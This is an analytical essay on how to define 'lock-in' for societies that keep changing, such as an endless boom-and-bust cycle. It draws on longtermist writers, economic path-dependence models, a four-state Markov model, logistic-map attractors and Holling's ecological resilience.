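# Whether Lock-in Requires Persistence: Defining Lock-in for Societies That Keep Changing

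## The question and the cases that test it

In writing about the long-term future of humanity, "lock-in" means that a society's future has in some way been settled. The usual example is a dictatorship that never falls. A harder case is a society that swings between boom and bust forever. Fortunes change hands and governments fall, but each boom or bust is much like the ones before. Whether that society is locked in depends on what the term means, and the people who use it have not agreed on one meaning.

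The philosopher William MacAskill raises the case in passing in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025). He considers a natural definition, on which a locked-in state is any state of society that very probably persists over time. He points out that a loose reading of "persists" would include societies that nobody would call locked in, while a strict reading would exclude a society stuck in "a narrow range of trajectories" that are themselves in motion, such as a boom-and-bust cycle. He assumes that such a society is locked in, but this is an intuition, and a definition might give reasons to reject it.

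Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) contains an older and fuller version of the case. One of its four families of long-run scenarios is "recurrent collapse", in which a worldwide civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds itself without end. Bostrom argues that the cause of such a cycle couldn't be an accident that strikes only some civilisations, or a problem that an advanced civilisation has a realistic chance of fixing, because sooner or later one of them would escape the cycle. It also couldn't be so severe that it kills everybody. Something would have to keep the level of civilisation within a fairly narrow range, like a very well-tuned thermostat. He doubts that anything would do so for ever. Even after many millennia of swings, he expects the cycle to end in one of three ways: the permanent destruction of humankind, a stable civilisation, or a change in the human condition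 so deep that he calls the result "posthuman". The endless cycle may therefore never happen, but it is still a useful test because a definition of lock-in should give some answer about it. A cycle that ran for only ten thousand years would raise most of the same difficulties.

### Why anyone wants a definition

Lock-in matters to people who want to know where effort now would do the most good for the far future. MacAskill offers some illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, gets a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 20 percentage points to the probability of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as they could be would add the missing 90% with probability 80%, a gain of 72%,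 which is thirty-six times as large.

Trying to shape the long-term future is worthwhile only if people alive today can do something that lasts. A common objection is that they can't, because the effects of what we do "wash out" over a long enough time. MacAskill says that an action's effects wash out by a given time if the action makes no predictable difference, or a negligible one, to the value of any later time. Extinction seems to be an exception because it is permanent. Any other exception must have effects that meet three conditions. They must be path-dependent, meaning that they depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. They must last for a significant fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And they must predictably change the expected value of the future.

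Lock-in is the obvious candidate for how an event this century could have very long-lasting effects, so its definition matters in practice. If some event this century tipped the world into an endless cycle of boom and bust, people ten thousand years later would still be living with the consequences, even though their world had never stopped changing. Anyone who looked only for societies that stop changing would overlook that event when deciding what to prevent.

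Civilisation has been in constant flux so far, which seems to support the sceptics. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the essay in MacAskill's series that deals with lock-in, uses two analogies to argue that this does not prove the flux will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then drops into a slot. A ball rolling over hilly country changes speed and direction many times before it comes to rest in a valley. Because both balls eventually stop, neither analogy covers the boom-and-bust society, which is like a ball that rolls from one side of a valley to the other forever and never climbs out.

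Holden Karnofsky draws the contrast more sharply in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post about the gaps in his own argument that this century could matter more than any other. He uses "lock-in" to mean that key things about a society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The opposite is "dynamism", where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. He thinks most of his argument holds without lock-in, though lock-in would raise the stakes a good deal. When he sorts possible futures, he needs a third category between the two. In it, competition never stops and nobody fixes anything on purpose, yet the outcome is predictable in the ways that matter, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings end up nearly everywhere.

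### Six terms

A bank account can illustrate the vocabulary. Salary comes in on the first of the month, rent goes out on the third, and grocery purchases gradually reduce the rest.

A *state* is a description of a society at one time, at a chosen level of detail. The account's state is its balance on one morning, say £412.07. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that a society passes through, like the column of balances on the statement. A *feature* is one aspect of a society, such as who rules it or which values guide the powerful. The owner's name is a feature of the account, and it can stay the same while the balance changes.

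A *band* is a limited set of states that a society moves among without leaving. If the account's balance always stays between £50 and £2,300, that range is its band, however much the balance changes within it. *Granularity* is how finely one tells states apart. Measured to the penny, the balance is hardly ever the same on any two mornings. If the only states are "in credit" and "overdrawn", the account has been in the same state for years. The *horizon* is the length of time a claim of lock-in covers. It is safe to claim that the account will stay in credit for the next week, but risky to claim that it will for the next forty years.

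With societies, someone has to choose the features, the granularity and the horizon, and people choose differently. Bostrom points out that the future of humanity, taken literally, includes what you will eat for breakfast next Thursday. It becomes a topic only when one ignores details and short-term fluctuations and asks about the features that matter most, and he grants that people can reasonably disagree about which those are. His own list includes whether humanity goes extinct, whether it settles the galaxy, and whether the quality of life rises or falls radically. For extinction he suggests a horizon of a hundred thousand years, far shorter than the billions of years Karnofsky considers.

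The distant future can sometimes be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location one hour into her journey may be impossible to predict, even though everyone knows she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, a society's long-run state could be predictable even if its next few centuries are not.

The boom-and-bust society seems less of an oddity when granularity and horizon are considered together. Bostrom observes that, over an endless horizon, a closed system (one that nothing from outside disturbs) with finitely many possible states must either settle into one state for good or return to states it has already been in. If there are a thousand possible states, for example, at least one must have come up twice after a thousand and one steps. The same reasoning may still apply to a real society with infinitely many possible states, because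 there may be only finitely many that anyone could tell apart.

This is weaker than it may sound. The repeats need not come in a regular order if chance plays a part, and the set of recurring states might be large enough to include almost anything a society could be. A repeat may also take longer to occur than any period worth discussing. Bostrom himself rejects the cyclical view of actual history, partly because humans have existed for only about two hundred thousand years, which is far too short for our species to have gone through every condition it is capable of.

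### Five test cases

Any proposed definition has to say something about each of these.

1. The frozen dictatorship: one regime rules with the same laws and the same values for as long as civilisation lasts. Nothing important about it ever changes.
2. The boom-and-bust society: it swings between prosperity and collapse for ever. No single condition lasts, and no third condition ever arrives.
3. The pleasant society: life is free, comfortable and varied, and it stays that way for thousands of years while fashions, ideas and governments come and go.
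4. The ruler who will not change: someone with full power could turn society in a new direction on any given morning. The ruler never does, because the ruler never comes to want to.
5. The settled hegemon: one country has become the world's leading power and no rival will displace it. Its regime later changes greatly, perhaps more than once.

The first case is the one most people have in mind, a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely. Karnofsky gives several reasons why no past dictatorship has done so. Rulers age and die, and a lot changes in the handover. New generations arrive with other values. No government has been able to watch everything that goes on under it, droughts and shortages disrupt plans, and many governments want improvement more than permanence. Rivals also attack. He argues that advanced technology could remove most of these obstacles, though he is least certain about rivalry.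 His extreme example is a population of digital people, minds that run as software, in a virtual world programmed to reset whenever any key thing changes. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

The last three cases also come from MacAskill, though the names are not his. The pleasant society is his "common-sense utopia", roughly our own world without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want. It does not seem locked in to him. The ruler who will not change represents a kind of scenario he considers central to the idea of lock-in. The settled hegemon is based on his example of either the United States or China becoming dominant after someone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any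 human, that reliably does what its makers intend. The form of government might change a great deal afterwards, but which country won could still affect how good the far future is.

### A model with four states

Words like "stuck" and "settled" are imprecise, but a small model helps clarify them for the first two cases. MacAskill mentions in a note that one could treat lock-in as something that happens in a Markov process, a series of random steps in which the probabilities for a society's next state depend only on its present state, not on how long it has been there or how it got there.

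The model has four states and takes one step per century. "Open" is a society whose future is not yet settled, "boom" and "bust" are the two halves of the cycle, and "frozen" is the dictatorship. The states are very coarse, since everything that can happen within an open century, including wars and revolutions, counts as the same state. The probabilities are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

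An open society stays open the next century with probability 0.8, and moves to boom or frozen with probability 0.1 each. A frozen society stays frozen, so a society can enter the boom-bust cycle only through a boom. After either a boom or a bust, the next century is a boom or a bust with probability 0.5 each. Booms and busts therefore follow one another like coin tosses, and two or three busts in a row are not unusual.

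In the table, each row is the present century and each column the next one.

| First version | Open | Boom | Bust | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Boom | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bust | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a particular trajectory is the product of the entries for each of its transitions. For example, a society that is open now might stay open for one more century and then go through boom, bust, bust and boom. The probability of this trajectory is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01.

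In the second version, a society in the boom, bust or frozen state returns to open with probability 0.001 per century. The other probabilities in those three rows are multiplied by 0.999 so that each row still sums to 1. The row for an open society is unchanged, so a society that returns to open faces the same chances as one that never left.

| Second version | Open | Boom | Bust | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
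| Open | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Boom | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0 |
| Bust | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0 |
| Frozen | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

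## Lock-in as the persistence of a state or feature

Most definitions of lock-in require something to last a long time. On these definitions, the frozen dictatorship is locked in because its regime, laws and values will very probably still exist thousands of years from now. The boom-and-bust society is locked in only if something about it also lasts, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

### What the definitions require

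Lukas Finnveden, who works on risks from advanced AI, described lock-in as "predictable stability" in a 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters. On his account, a property of the world is locked in if it very probably "will hold for a very large amount of time". He bases this probability on what a highly informed, reasonable observer would believe, because people can be wrong about what will last and he considers objective probability a fraught concept.

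This definition applies to a single feature of a society, not to its whole state. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which Finnveden wrote with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most important feature is a set of values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people can. Finnveden explains that such systems could store a set of values as minds that hold them, with error correction to prevent random loss of information. Institutions built from these systems could pursue the values faithfully. If the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, even if populations and technologies changed beyond recognition.

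Finnveden sets this possibility against four more confident claims about the long-run future. The first is that humanity will almost certainly be extinct within a million years. The second is that Darwinian competition will turn intelligent life into whatever reproduces fastest. The third, which someone with strong views about moral truth might hold, is that reflection will lead all intelligent life to the same higher goal. The fourth, which a sceptic might hold, is that things will keep changing, so nobody will ever be able to predict any important feature of the next thousand years. The boom-and-bust society doesn't fit the sceptic's claim, because it never stops changing, yet anyone who understands the cycle can predict a lot about the next thousand years.

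Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, had already worked on a narrower idea, based on Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that began on Earth. The values last because whoever holds all the power keeps the same values, so this definition includes a cause as well as a duration. It does not address a society that swings between boom and bust without anybody in charge.

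MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is also mainly about values. In it, lock-in occurs when a single ideology or value system, or a set of them, takes over part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces some of the book's reasoning. Competition between cultures puts pressure on values to change, and that pressure would be much weaker in a world that had converged on a single value system. MacAskill would like humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before any such point. His ideal is a "long reflection", a stable and safe period, perhaps many centuries long, in which people debate what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible.

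The long reflection is a difficult case for a definition of lock-in based only on duration. It is a stable state of the world that MacAskill wants to last for centuries, but he recommends it as a way to avoid locking in the wrong values. The world would stay safe while people's opinions kept changing, so whether the long reflection counts as lock-in depends on which of those two features one considers.

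Karnofsky's contrast between lock-in and dynamism also depends on duration. He argues that lock-in might eventually prevail because a society that doesn't want it keeps getting chances to change its mind, whereas one that wants it for even a few years could become locked in indefinitely. The second version of the four-state model has the same asymmetry, since in any century an open society is a hundred times as likely to freeze as a frozen one is to reopen.

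Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, has tried to make the idea measurable. It counts a feature as locked in if the feature stays constant, within error bounds, from one time to another, much later time. The error bounds are the range within which people would still describe the feature as fundamentally the same, and the group plans to set them case by case. For example, it counts the Great Wall of China as locked in over 2,600 years, even though not every brick is in its original place. The group acknowledges that most lock-in of this kind doesn't matter to people worried about the future. It concentrates on features of human culture, such as values, power structures and norms, and on cases where their stability would do harm.

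### The economists' version

Economists were using the term for markets decades earlier. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Railways are a simple case. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* points out that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting railways use the same gauge.

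A small example with made-up numbers shows how a market like this gets stuck. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A by four points, and the other half prefer B by four points. Each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth one more point to the next person. At first, everybody buys the one they prefer, so the lead passes back and forth by chance. But once A is five buyers ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, because its lead is worth five points to them and their preference is worth only four. They buy A too, so its lead keeps growing and nobody buys B again. If a few early buyers had arrived in a different order, B might have won.

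*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of Arthur's work, lists four features of such choices. The result may be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally. It is inflexible, in that ordinary policy measures such as a modest subsidy cannot always shift market shares. Knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which option will win. Small historical events do not always average out, which economists call "non-ergodicity".

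One technology stays dominant in this market, even though the buyers are always new and the technology itself keeps improving. Arthur's lock-in is therefore the persistence of a feature, as Finnveden's is, though it also comes in degrees. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) quotes a line from the 1989 article in which a dominant technology "becomes progressively more 'locked in'" as it emerges.

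After reviewing the later literature, Cantner and Vannuccini conclude that a technology's dominance of a market is transitory, mainly because somebody eventually invents a new technology. Many models of lock-in exclude this possibility by fixing the list of alternatives at the start. In one standard model, a coloured ball is repeatedly drawn from an urn and put back with another of the same colour, so a colour that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Cantner and Vannuccini describe a variant by Marengo and Zeppini in which each draw of one special ball introduces a new colour, so the leading colour can lose its position.

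The same weakness affects longer-term claims about societies. A frozen society looks permanent in a model whose only other states are open, boom and bust. Nobody can list every condition that a real society might enter over a million years, and one missing from the list might end the freeze. Finnveden's reasonable observer would have to allow for such missing conditions before calling anything very probable.

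### Why persistence seems essential

Persistence seems essential to lock-in because the effects of an action may fade over time. For example, a reform that improves life for only two hundred years does not benefit people in the year 5000.

MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves look for durable effects in conditions that tend to last once they begin, which *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) calls "persistent states". An earlier version of the paper called them "attractor states", a term that is still common. Human extinction is one, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper counts humanity's survival as another. The two differ enormously in long-run value, so even a small change in the probability of ending up in one or the other could matter a great deal. The paper also considers choices among persistent states in which humanity survives,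 and a permanent dictatorship would be one such state.

Attractor states also make the far future easier to think about. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this point to answer the objection that nobody can forecast thousands of years ahead. A person who helps to prevent extinction doesn't need to know what people will be doing in ten thousand years, only that humanity, had it gone extinct, would still be extinct then.

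The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, makes this reasoning precise. He considers attempts to bring about some state S when the world would otherwise have been in a state other than S. How much good this does depends on four things:

- how much better S is than the alternative;
- how far anyone can raise the probability of S;
- how persistent S is, meaning how low its chance of ending is in each period or, more generally, how long one should expect it to last;
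- how persistent the alternative is.

The last item is easy to forget. Suppose people in the four-state model's open society prevent a slide into the boom-and-bust cycle this century. Their society stays open for about five centuries on average, and half the time it then enters the cycle anyway. In those cases the effort only delayed the slide, however persistent the cycle itself may be.

Tarsney calls anything that could cancel an intervention's effect an "exogenous nullifying event". The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that there are two types, which match the last two items in the list. Either a later event ends S, or a later event would have brought S about anyway. For example, a pandemic-prevention programme might save civilisation this century, but an asteroid might destroy it in the next. Or a constitution might protect a right that a later movement would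 have won anyway.

In Tarsney's model, such events arrive at a rate r. The probability that none has arrived by time t is e^(−rt), which shrinks steadily towards zero. If p is the increase in the probability of S, and V(t) is how much better the world is at time t for being in S, then the expected value of the intervention is

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral adds up all future times. If V(t) is the same every year, this comes to p × V / r.

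Suppose r is one in ten thousand per year. The chance that the effect is still intact is about 90% after a thousand years, 37% after ten thousand, and less than one in twenty thousand after a hundred thousand. S is therefore worth only ten thousand times its yearly value, even though the calculation covers an endless future. Suppose also that S is the survival of a civilisation of ten billion people, each of whom gains one healthy year of life per year. Survival is then worth a hundred trillion healthy years. Tarsney's benchmark for near-term good is $1 million spent on public health in poor countries, with an expected gain of 10,000 healthy years. To match it, $1 million spent on preventing extinction would have to raise the probability of survival by one in ten billion. If r were one in a hundred per year, the required increase would be a hundred times larger, or one in a hundred million.

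Persistence matters even more if civilisation grows. In one of Tarsney's two models, humanity settles space, and the potential value of civilisation eventually grows with the cube of time. If V(t) were proportional to the cube of time from the start, halving r would make S worth sixteen times as much, compared with twice as much if V were constant. The increase is larger because most of the value would lie in the distant years that a high rate of cancelling events cuts off.

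All of this is a strong argument that something must last, but it doesn't show that the society itself must stay in one condition. In a footnote, Tarsney gives an example of a lasting benefit without a lasting state. The quality of a society's moral values moves up or down one step at random in each period, and someone raises it from +2 to +3. The society won't stay at +3, or even reliably above +2, but its expected position at every later time is one step higher than it would otherwise have been. Tarsney sets such cases aside because he thinks that most plausible ways to improve the far future do aim at a persistent state. An event that tipped a society into the boom-and-bust cycle would also have an effect that outlasted every individual boom and bust.

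### The cycle under strict persistence

Under the strictest form of the persistence view, lock-in depends on how long a society stays in its current state without a break. In the second version of the four-state model, where every state has some way out, the chance that a frozen society lasts another ten centuries is 0.999^10, or about 99%. For a boom, it is 0.4995^10, or about 0.1%.

| State | Chance of leaving each century | Average stay in centuries | Chance of lasting ten more centuries |
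|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2 | 5 | 11% |
| Boom | 0.5005 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Bust | 0.5005 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Frozen | 0.001 | 1,000 | 99% |

By this test, the frozen society is locked in and the society cycling between boom and bust is not. The test also puts an open society closer to lock-in than the cycling one, because an open society is about a hundred times as likely as a boom to last another ten centuries. This ranking seems wrong, since an open society can still move to any of the other three states, while a society in a boom or bust has only a one-in-a-thousand chance each century of leaving the cycle.

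Some economists have come close to accepting this verdict. Cantner and Vannuccini describe a model by Silverberg and Lehnert in which new techniques arrive at random, compete with the old ones, and set off long waves of growth and decline. They present it as a case where innovation breaks a tendency towards lock-in. This is reasonable for a question about technologies, because no technique keeps its position. But it would be odd to say that a society has escaped lock-in when each generation lives through the same waves.

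Two versions of the persistence view also differ on states that last by luck. A society in the cycle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten more centuries of unbroken boom. If that happened, the boom would be locked in for that time under Formation Research's definition, because it stayed constant over a long interval. It would not be locked in under Finnveden's, because no informed observer would have expected it to last, and even after ten centuries the next century would still be about as likely to bring a bust as a boom. Finnveden's definition is more useful for deciding what to prevent, because that decision depends on what will probably last, and a lucky run gives no information about that in this model.

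### Error bounds and better-chosen features

Defenders of persistence can reply that the strict test measures the wrong thing. Formation Research uses error bounds because nothing stays exactly the same. It lists the Earth's temperature among the features that tend to remain stable, although local temperatures rise and fall every day and every year. The temperature is stable only if one treats those swings as too small to count.

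The boom-and-bust society can be treated the same way. Suppose that its average income always stays between £3,000 a year, at the bottom of a bust, and £30,000, at the top of a boom. With error bounds of £3,000 and £30,000, income would count as constant for as long as the cycle continued. Those bounds are very wide, but a historian comparing the cycle with a civilisation that settles the galaxy might think them narrow enough.

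A defender can also choose a different feature. Finnveden's definition allows any property of the world, including "is in either a boom or a bust". A society that has this property now has a 99.9% chance of still having it next century. Its chance of keeping the property for ten more centuries is about 99%, the same as the chance that a frozen society stays frozen. Choosing this feature reverses the verdict on the cycle, although the society is the same.

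"Has cycles" is a more natural description, but it is not quite the same feature. Historians can tell whether a society is in a boom or a bust from a single century, but to tell that it has cycles they need a stretch of its trajectory long enough to include both. If a definition asks whether a feature is constant, the answer can therefore depend on the length of the stretch. A society with two-hundred-year cycles would seem to have none if historians checked only fifty years at a time. The defender can solve this by specifying the length, just as Finnveden and Formation Research already have to decide how long counts as "very long".

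If we can choose which features to consider, the persistence view can also describe the settled hegemon. The same country leads the world throughout, so its leadership is locked in, but its form of government is not. The pleasant society is a harder case, because comfort and freedom persist there for thousands of years, and if this was very likely from the start, they are locked in by Finnveden's definition. MacAskill's intuition is that this society is not locked in at all. A defender of the persistence view can reply that the disagreement is only about words, since the comfort is locked in, though nobody minds, and ideas and governments can change as freely as ever. The defender can say the same of the long reflection, where safety is locked in but moral opinion can still change.

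The boom-and-bust society then also counts as locked in, if the feature that persists is being in one of two states, boom or bust. But the definition gives no reason to stop at two. Being in one of the four states open, boom, bust or frozen is also a feature, and every society in the model, including the open one, is certain to keep it forever.

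## Lock-in as confinement to a band of states

One way to repair the persistence view is to require a society to stay within a set of states rather than a single state. MacAskill briefly suggests this in a note, where he says a society might instead persist "in some region of state space". State space is the set of all states a society could be in, and a band is a region of that space.

The same note gives two mathematical models of lock-in. One is an absorbing state, which a society in a model with random steps never leaves once it has entered. The other is an attracting fixed point, which nearby trajectories approach and then never leave. Both models describe a society that has stopped changing, so neither fits the boom-and-bust society. But each has a mathematical counterpart that allows for movement.

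### Closed classes

In the first version of the four-state model, frozen is an absorbing state, because a frozen society stays frozen with probability 1. Neither boom nor bust is absorbing, but from either of them, the probabilities of moving to boom and to bust add up to 1, so a society that enters the pair can't leave it. Mathematicians call such a set *closed*, and an absorbing state is a closed set with one member.

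A closed set can include more states than it needs. Boom, bust and frozen together form a closed set, and so do all four states. The persistence view had the same problem, because it gave no reason to stop at two states. A second condition gives a reason to stop. A *closed class* is a closed set in which a society can get from any state to any other, in one or more steps. Boom and bust form a closed class, but adding frozen breaks the second condition, because a frozen society never reaches a boom. The first version therefore has exactly two closed classes, the frozen state by itself and the boom-bust pair. The open state belongs to neither, because every open society eventually leaves it and never comes back.

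If we know which closed class a society is in, we can predict a good deal about it. If the class has finitely many states, the society keeps returning to each of them, and the share of time it spends in each approaches a fixed number, whichever state it started in. In the boom-bust example, the society spends half its time in each state. If booms gave way to busts with probability 0.1 per century, and busts gave way to booms with probability 0.3, it would spend three-quarters of its time in booms. We couldn't know whether the year 500,000 would fall in a boom, but we could put the probability at about three-quarters.

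### Leaks and horizons

In the second version of the model, every state has some way out, which removes both closed classes. A society can now go from bust to open, from open to frozen, and eventually back to bust, so the only closed class contains all four states. Even a one-in-a-million chance of escape would have this effect. If lock-in required a strictly closed class, no society in this version could become locked in, because every society is already in the only closed class.

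A usable definition therefore has to allow for bands that a society has a small chance of leaving. Over ten centuries, a society has about a 99% chance of staying within the boom-bust pair, the same as its chance of staying in the frozen state. The two probabilities are equal over any period, and over a thousand centuries both are 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Judged by confinement, the two societies are equally locked in, although one never changes and the other changes about every second century.

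The next table shows how the chance of staying inside a band depends on the size of the leak and on the horizon.

| Chance of leaving each century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With no leak, every entry would be 100% whatever the horizon. With a constant leak of any size, the chance of staying shrinks towards zero as the horizon gets longer, like the chance of a lasting effect in Tarsney's model. A claim that such a society is locked in is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a period and the minimum probability of staying for that long. The boom-bust pair counts as locked in for 105 centuries if the required probability is 90%, and for 692 centuries if it is 50%.

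A society may never leave the band if its chance of leaving shrinks fast enough over time. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand in the first century and halves in every later one. The chances never add up to more than two in a thousand, so the society has a better than 99.8% chance of staying forever, even though it could leave in any century. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the chance of leaving to shrink somewhat. As a civilisation approaches "technological maturity", the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could, new inventions stop upsetting the existing order. He also expects advanced technology to make natural disasters and rebellions easier to prevent. But the remaining risks might not shrink fast enough. If the chance of leaving levels off above zero, however low, the society will eventually leave the band.

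A definition must also distinguish a society that never leaves a band from one that leaves and later returns. In the second version of the model, a society that starts in a boom has a 37% chance of staying in the pair for a thousand centuries without a break. It has a higher chance, about 68%, of being in the pair at the end of that time, because it may have gone back to open and then entered the cycle again. A society that starts out frozen has about a 31% chance of being in the pair on the same date. The 37-point gap between these last two figures equals the chance of an unbroken stay, because once a society has returned to open, its prospects no longer depend on which state it came from. The chance of an unbroken stay is therefore the better measure of the lasting effects of an event today.

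### Cycles and chaos

In models of quantities such as income and population, the state is usually one or more numbers, and a rule determines how they change. The counterpart of a closed set in these models is an *invariant set*, a set of states that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. A fixed point is an invariant set with one member.

Invariance alone doesn't guarantee stability. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but the slightest draught will knock it over. An *attractor* is an invariant set that also draws in trajectories that start nearby, so a system returns to it after a small disturbance.

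A single equation can produce three kinds of attractor. It is the logistic equation, which biologists use to model the growth of a population, and Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, use it as the starting point for a model of competing technologies:

next x = a × x × (1 − x)

Here x could be a society's prosperity as a fraction of some maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1. The number a sets the strength of growth, and the factor (1 − x) holds growth back as x approaches the maximum. The table shows x over time for three societies that all start at 0.2.

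| a | First eight values | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | Stays at 0.60 |
| 3.2 | 0.20, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51 | Alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 |
| 3.9 | 0.20, 0.62, 0.92, 0.30, 0.82, 0.57, 0.96, 0.16 | Keeps moving between 0.095 and 0.975 without settling into a cycle |

The first society reaches an attracting fixed point. The second has a regular boom and bust, which is a step-by-step version of a *limit cycle*, a closed loop of states that nearby trajectories approach. The society moves around the loop on a regular schedule, so anyone who knows where it is now can predict where it will be ten steps later. A disturbance may make the next boom early or late, but the society returns to the same loop.

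Some cycles repeat without being attractors. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, compares them to a pendulum without friction. A push makes it swing in a wider arc, and nothing brings it back to the old one. A society with a cycle of this kind would look locked in as long as nothing disturbed it, but a series of small pushes could take it far from where it began.

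The third society is on a *chaotic attractor*. It never repeats itself, and small differences grow quickly. If it had started at 0.201 instead of 0.200, it would have been at 0.72 after eleven steps instead of 0.34. But its limits are easy to work out. The product x × (1 − x) is never more than 0.25, so x can never exceed 3.9 × 0.25 = 0.975. The lowest value comes straight after the highest, and is 3.9 × 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.095. The society is therefore confined to the band between 0.095 and 0.975, even though nobody can predict its state in the distant future.

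### Large swings and safe boundaries

The same issue arose in ecology. Holling argued that ecologists were using "stability" for two different properties, and proposed separating them. He kept *stability* for a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns, and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used *resilience* for the ability to absorb disturbances while keeping the same relationships between the system's parts. A very resilient system can therefore fluctuate widely and have low stability.

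His main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees in eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare in between. An outbreak requires a run of unusually dry years while the forest is full of mature fir. The budworm then multiplies faster than its predators and parasites can kill it. It destroys so much fir that its own numbers collapse, and its natural enemies regain control.

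Holling argues that the forest lasts because of these swings. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, and would eventually eliminate them. An outbreak kills the mature fir and gives the other trees room. Young fir then grows back and feeds later generations of budworm. A forest manager who held the insect at a constant level might therefore lose the mixture of trees that the outbreaks had maintained.

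One could describe the budworm's quiet years and outbreaks as a very large limit cycle, but Holling prefers to speak of a "domain of attraction", the set of starting points from which a system settles into the same behaviour. Predators and parasites create such a domain when budworm numbers are low, and occasionally a run of dry weather helps the insect escape from it. If the band includes only the quiet years, there were six escapes in less than three centuries, but if it also includes the outbreaks, there were none. The forest therefore supports the confinement view only if the wider band is used, and the question of how to choose a band also arises for societies.

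The lake trout of Lake Michigan had the opposite history. From 1898 to 1940 the annual catch fluctuated around six million pounds. It then rose for four years before the population collapsed, almost to extinction, by the 1950s. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a foreign predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. But Holling argues that decades of fishing had already pushed the trout close to the edge of their domain, without any obvious sign of trouble. If the lamprey hadn't come, something else would have pushed them out of it, so forty years of fairly steady catches were poor evidence that the trout would last.

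The pattern seems to extend beyond these two cases. Holling cites an analysis of thirty years of records on Canada's major forest insects. Where the climate was extreme, insect numbers fluctuated widely, but the populations could absorb extreme years. In milder regions, the numbers were steadier, but the populations coped less well with unusual weather. Human societies may not behave the same way, but the insect records show that one can't infer how strongly a system is confined from how much it moves.

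Holling proposes two measures of resilience that would also work for lock-in, and neither depends on how much the system moves around within its bounds. He pictures the system as a ball rolling in a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The first measure is the area from which the ball will not roll out through the gap, which partly determines whether a chance shock can push the system out. The second is the height of the gap's lowest point above the bottom of the bowl, which indicates how much the forces on the system would have to change before every trajectory escaped.

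In a market of competing technologies, network effects keep the leader in place. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff report that in simulations of Arthur's model, even changing the strength of these effects by several orders of magnitude was unlikely to dislodge a technology that had locked in. This is strong confinement by the second measure. Holling admits that his measures require an immense amount of knowledge about a system, and a simulated market is one of the few systems known that well.

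### What stays fixed

Holling defines resilience in terms of relationships, which could change while a society stayed within its band. Suppose that, in the society whose average income swings between £3,000 and £30,000 a year, plagues cause the busts for the first thousand years and debt crises cause them for the next thousand. The society has stayed in its band, but a new cycle has replaced the old one. Whether it was locked in to the same thing throughout depends on whether lock-in applies to the band or to the mechanism behind it. The mechanism matters more to someone who wants to know how to get out, because a vaccine could help prevent plagues but not debt crises.

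Researchers have also looked for what stays the same in an organisation while its behaviour changes. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes three phases. At first an organisation has many options, and nobody can predict which decision will turn out to matter. One decision then starts a self-reinforcing process in which one way of working becomes dominant and the other options gradually close. In the last phase the organisation is locked in.

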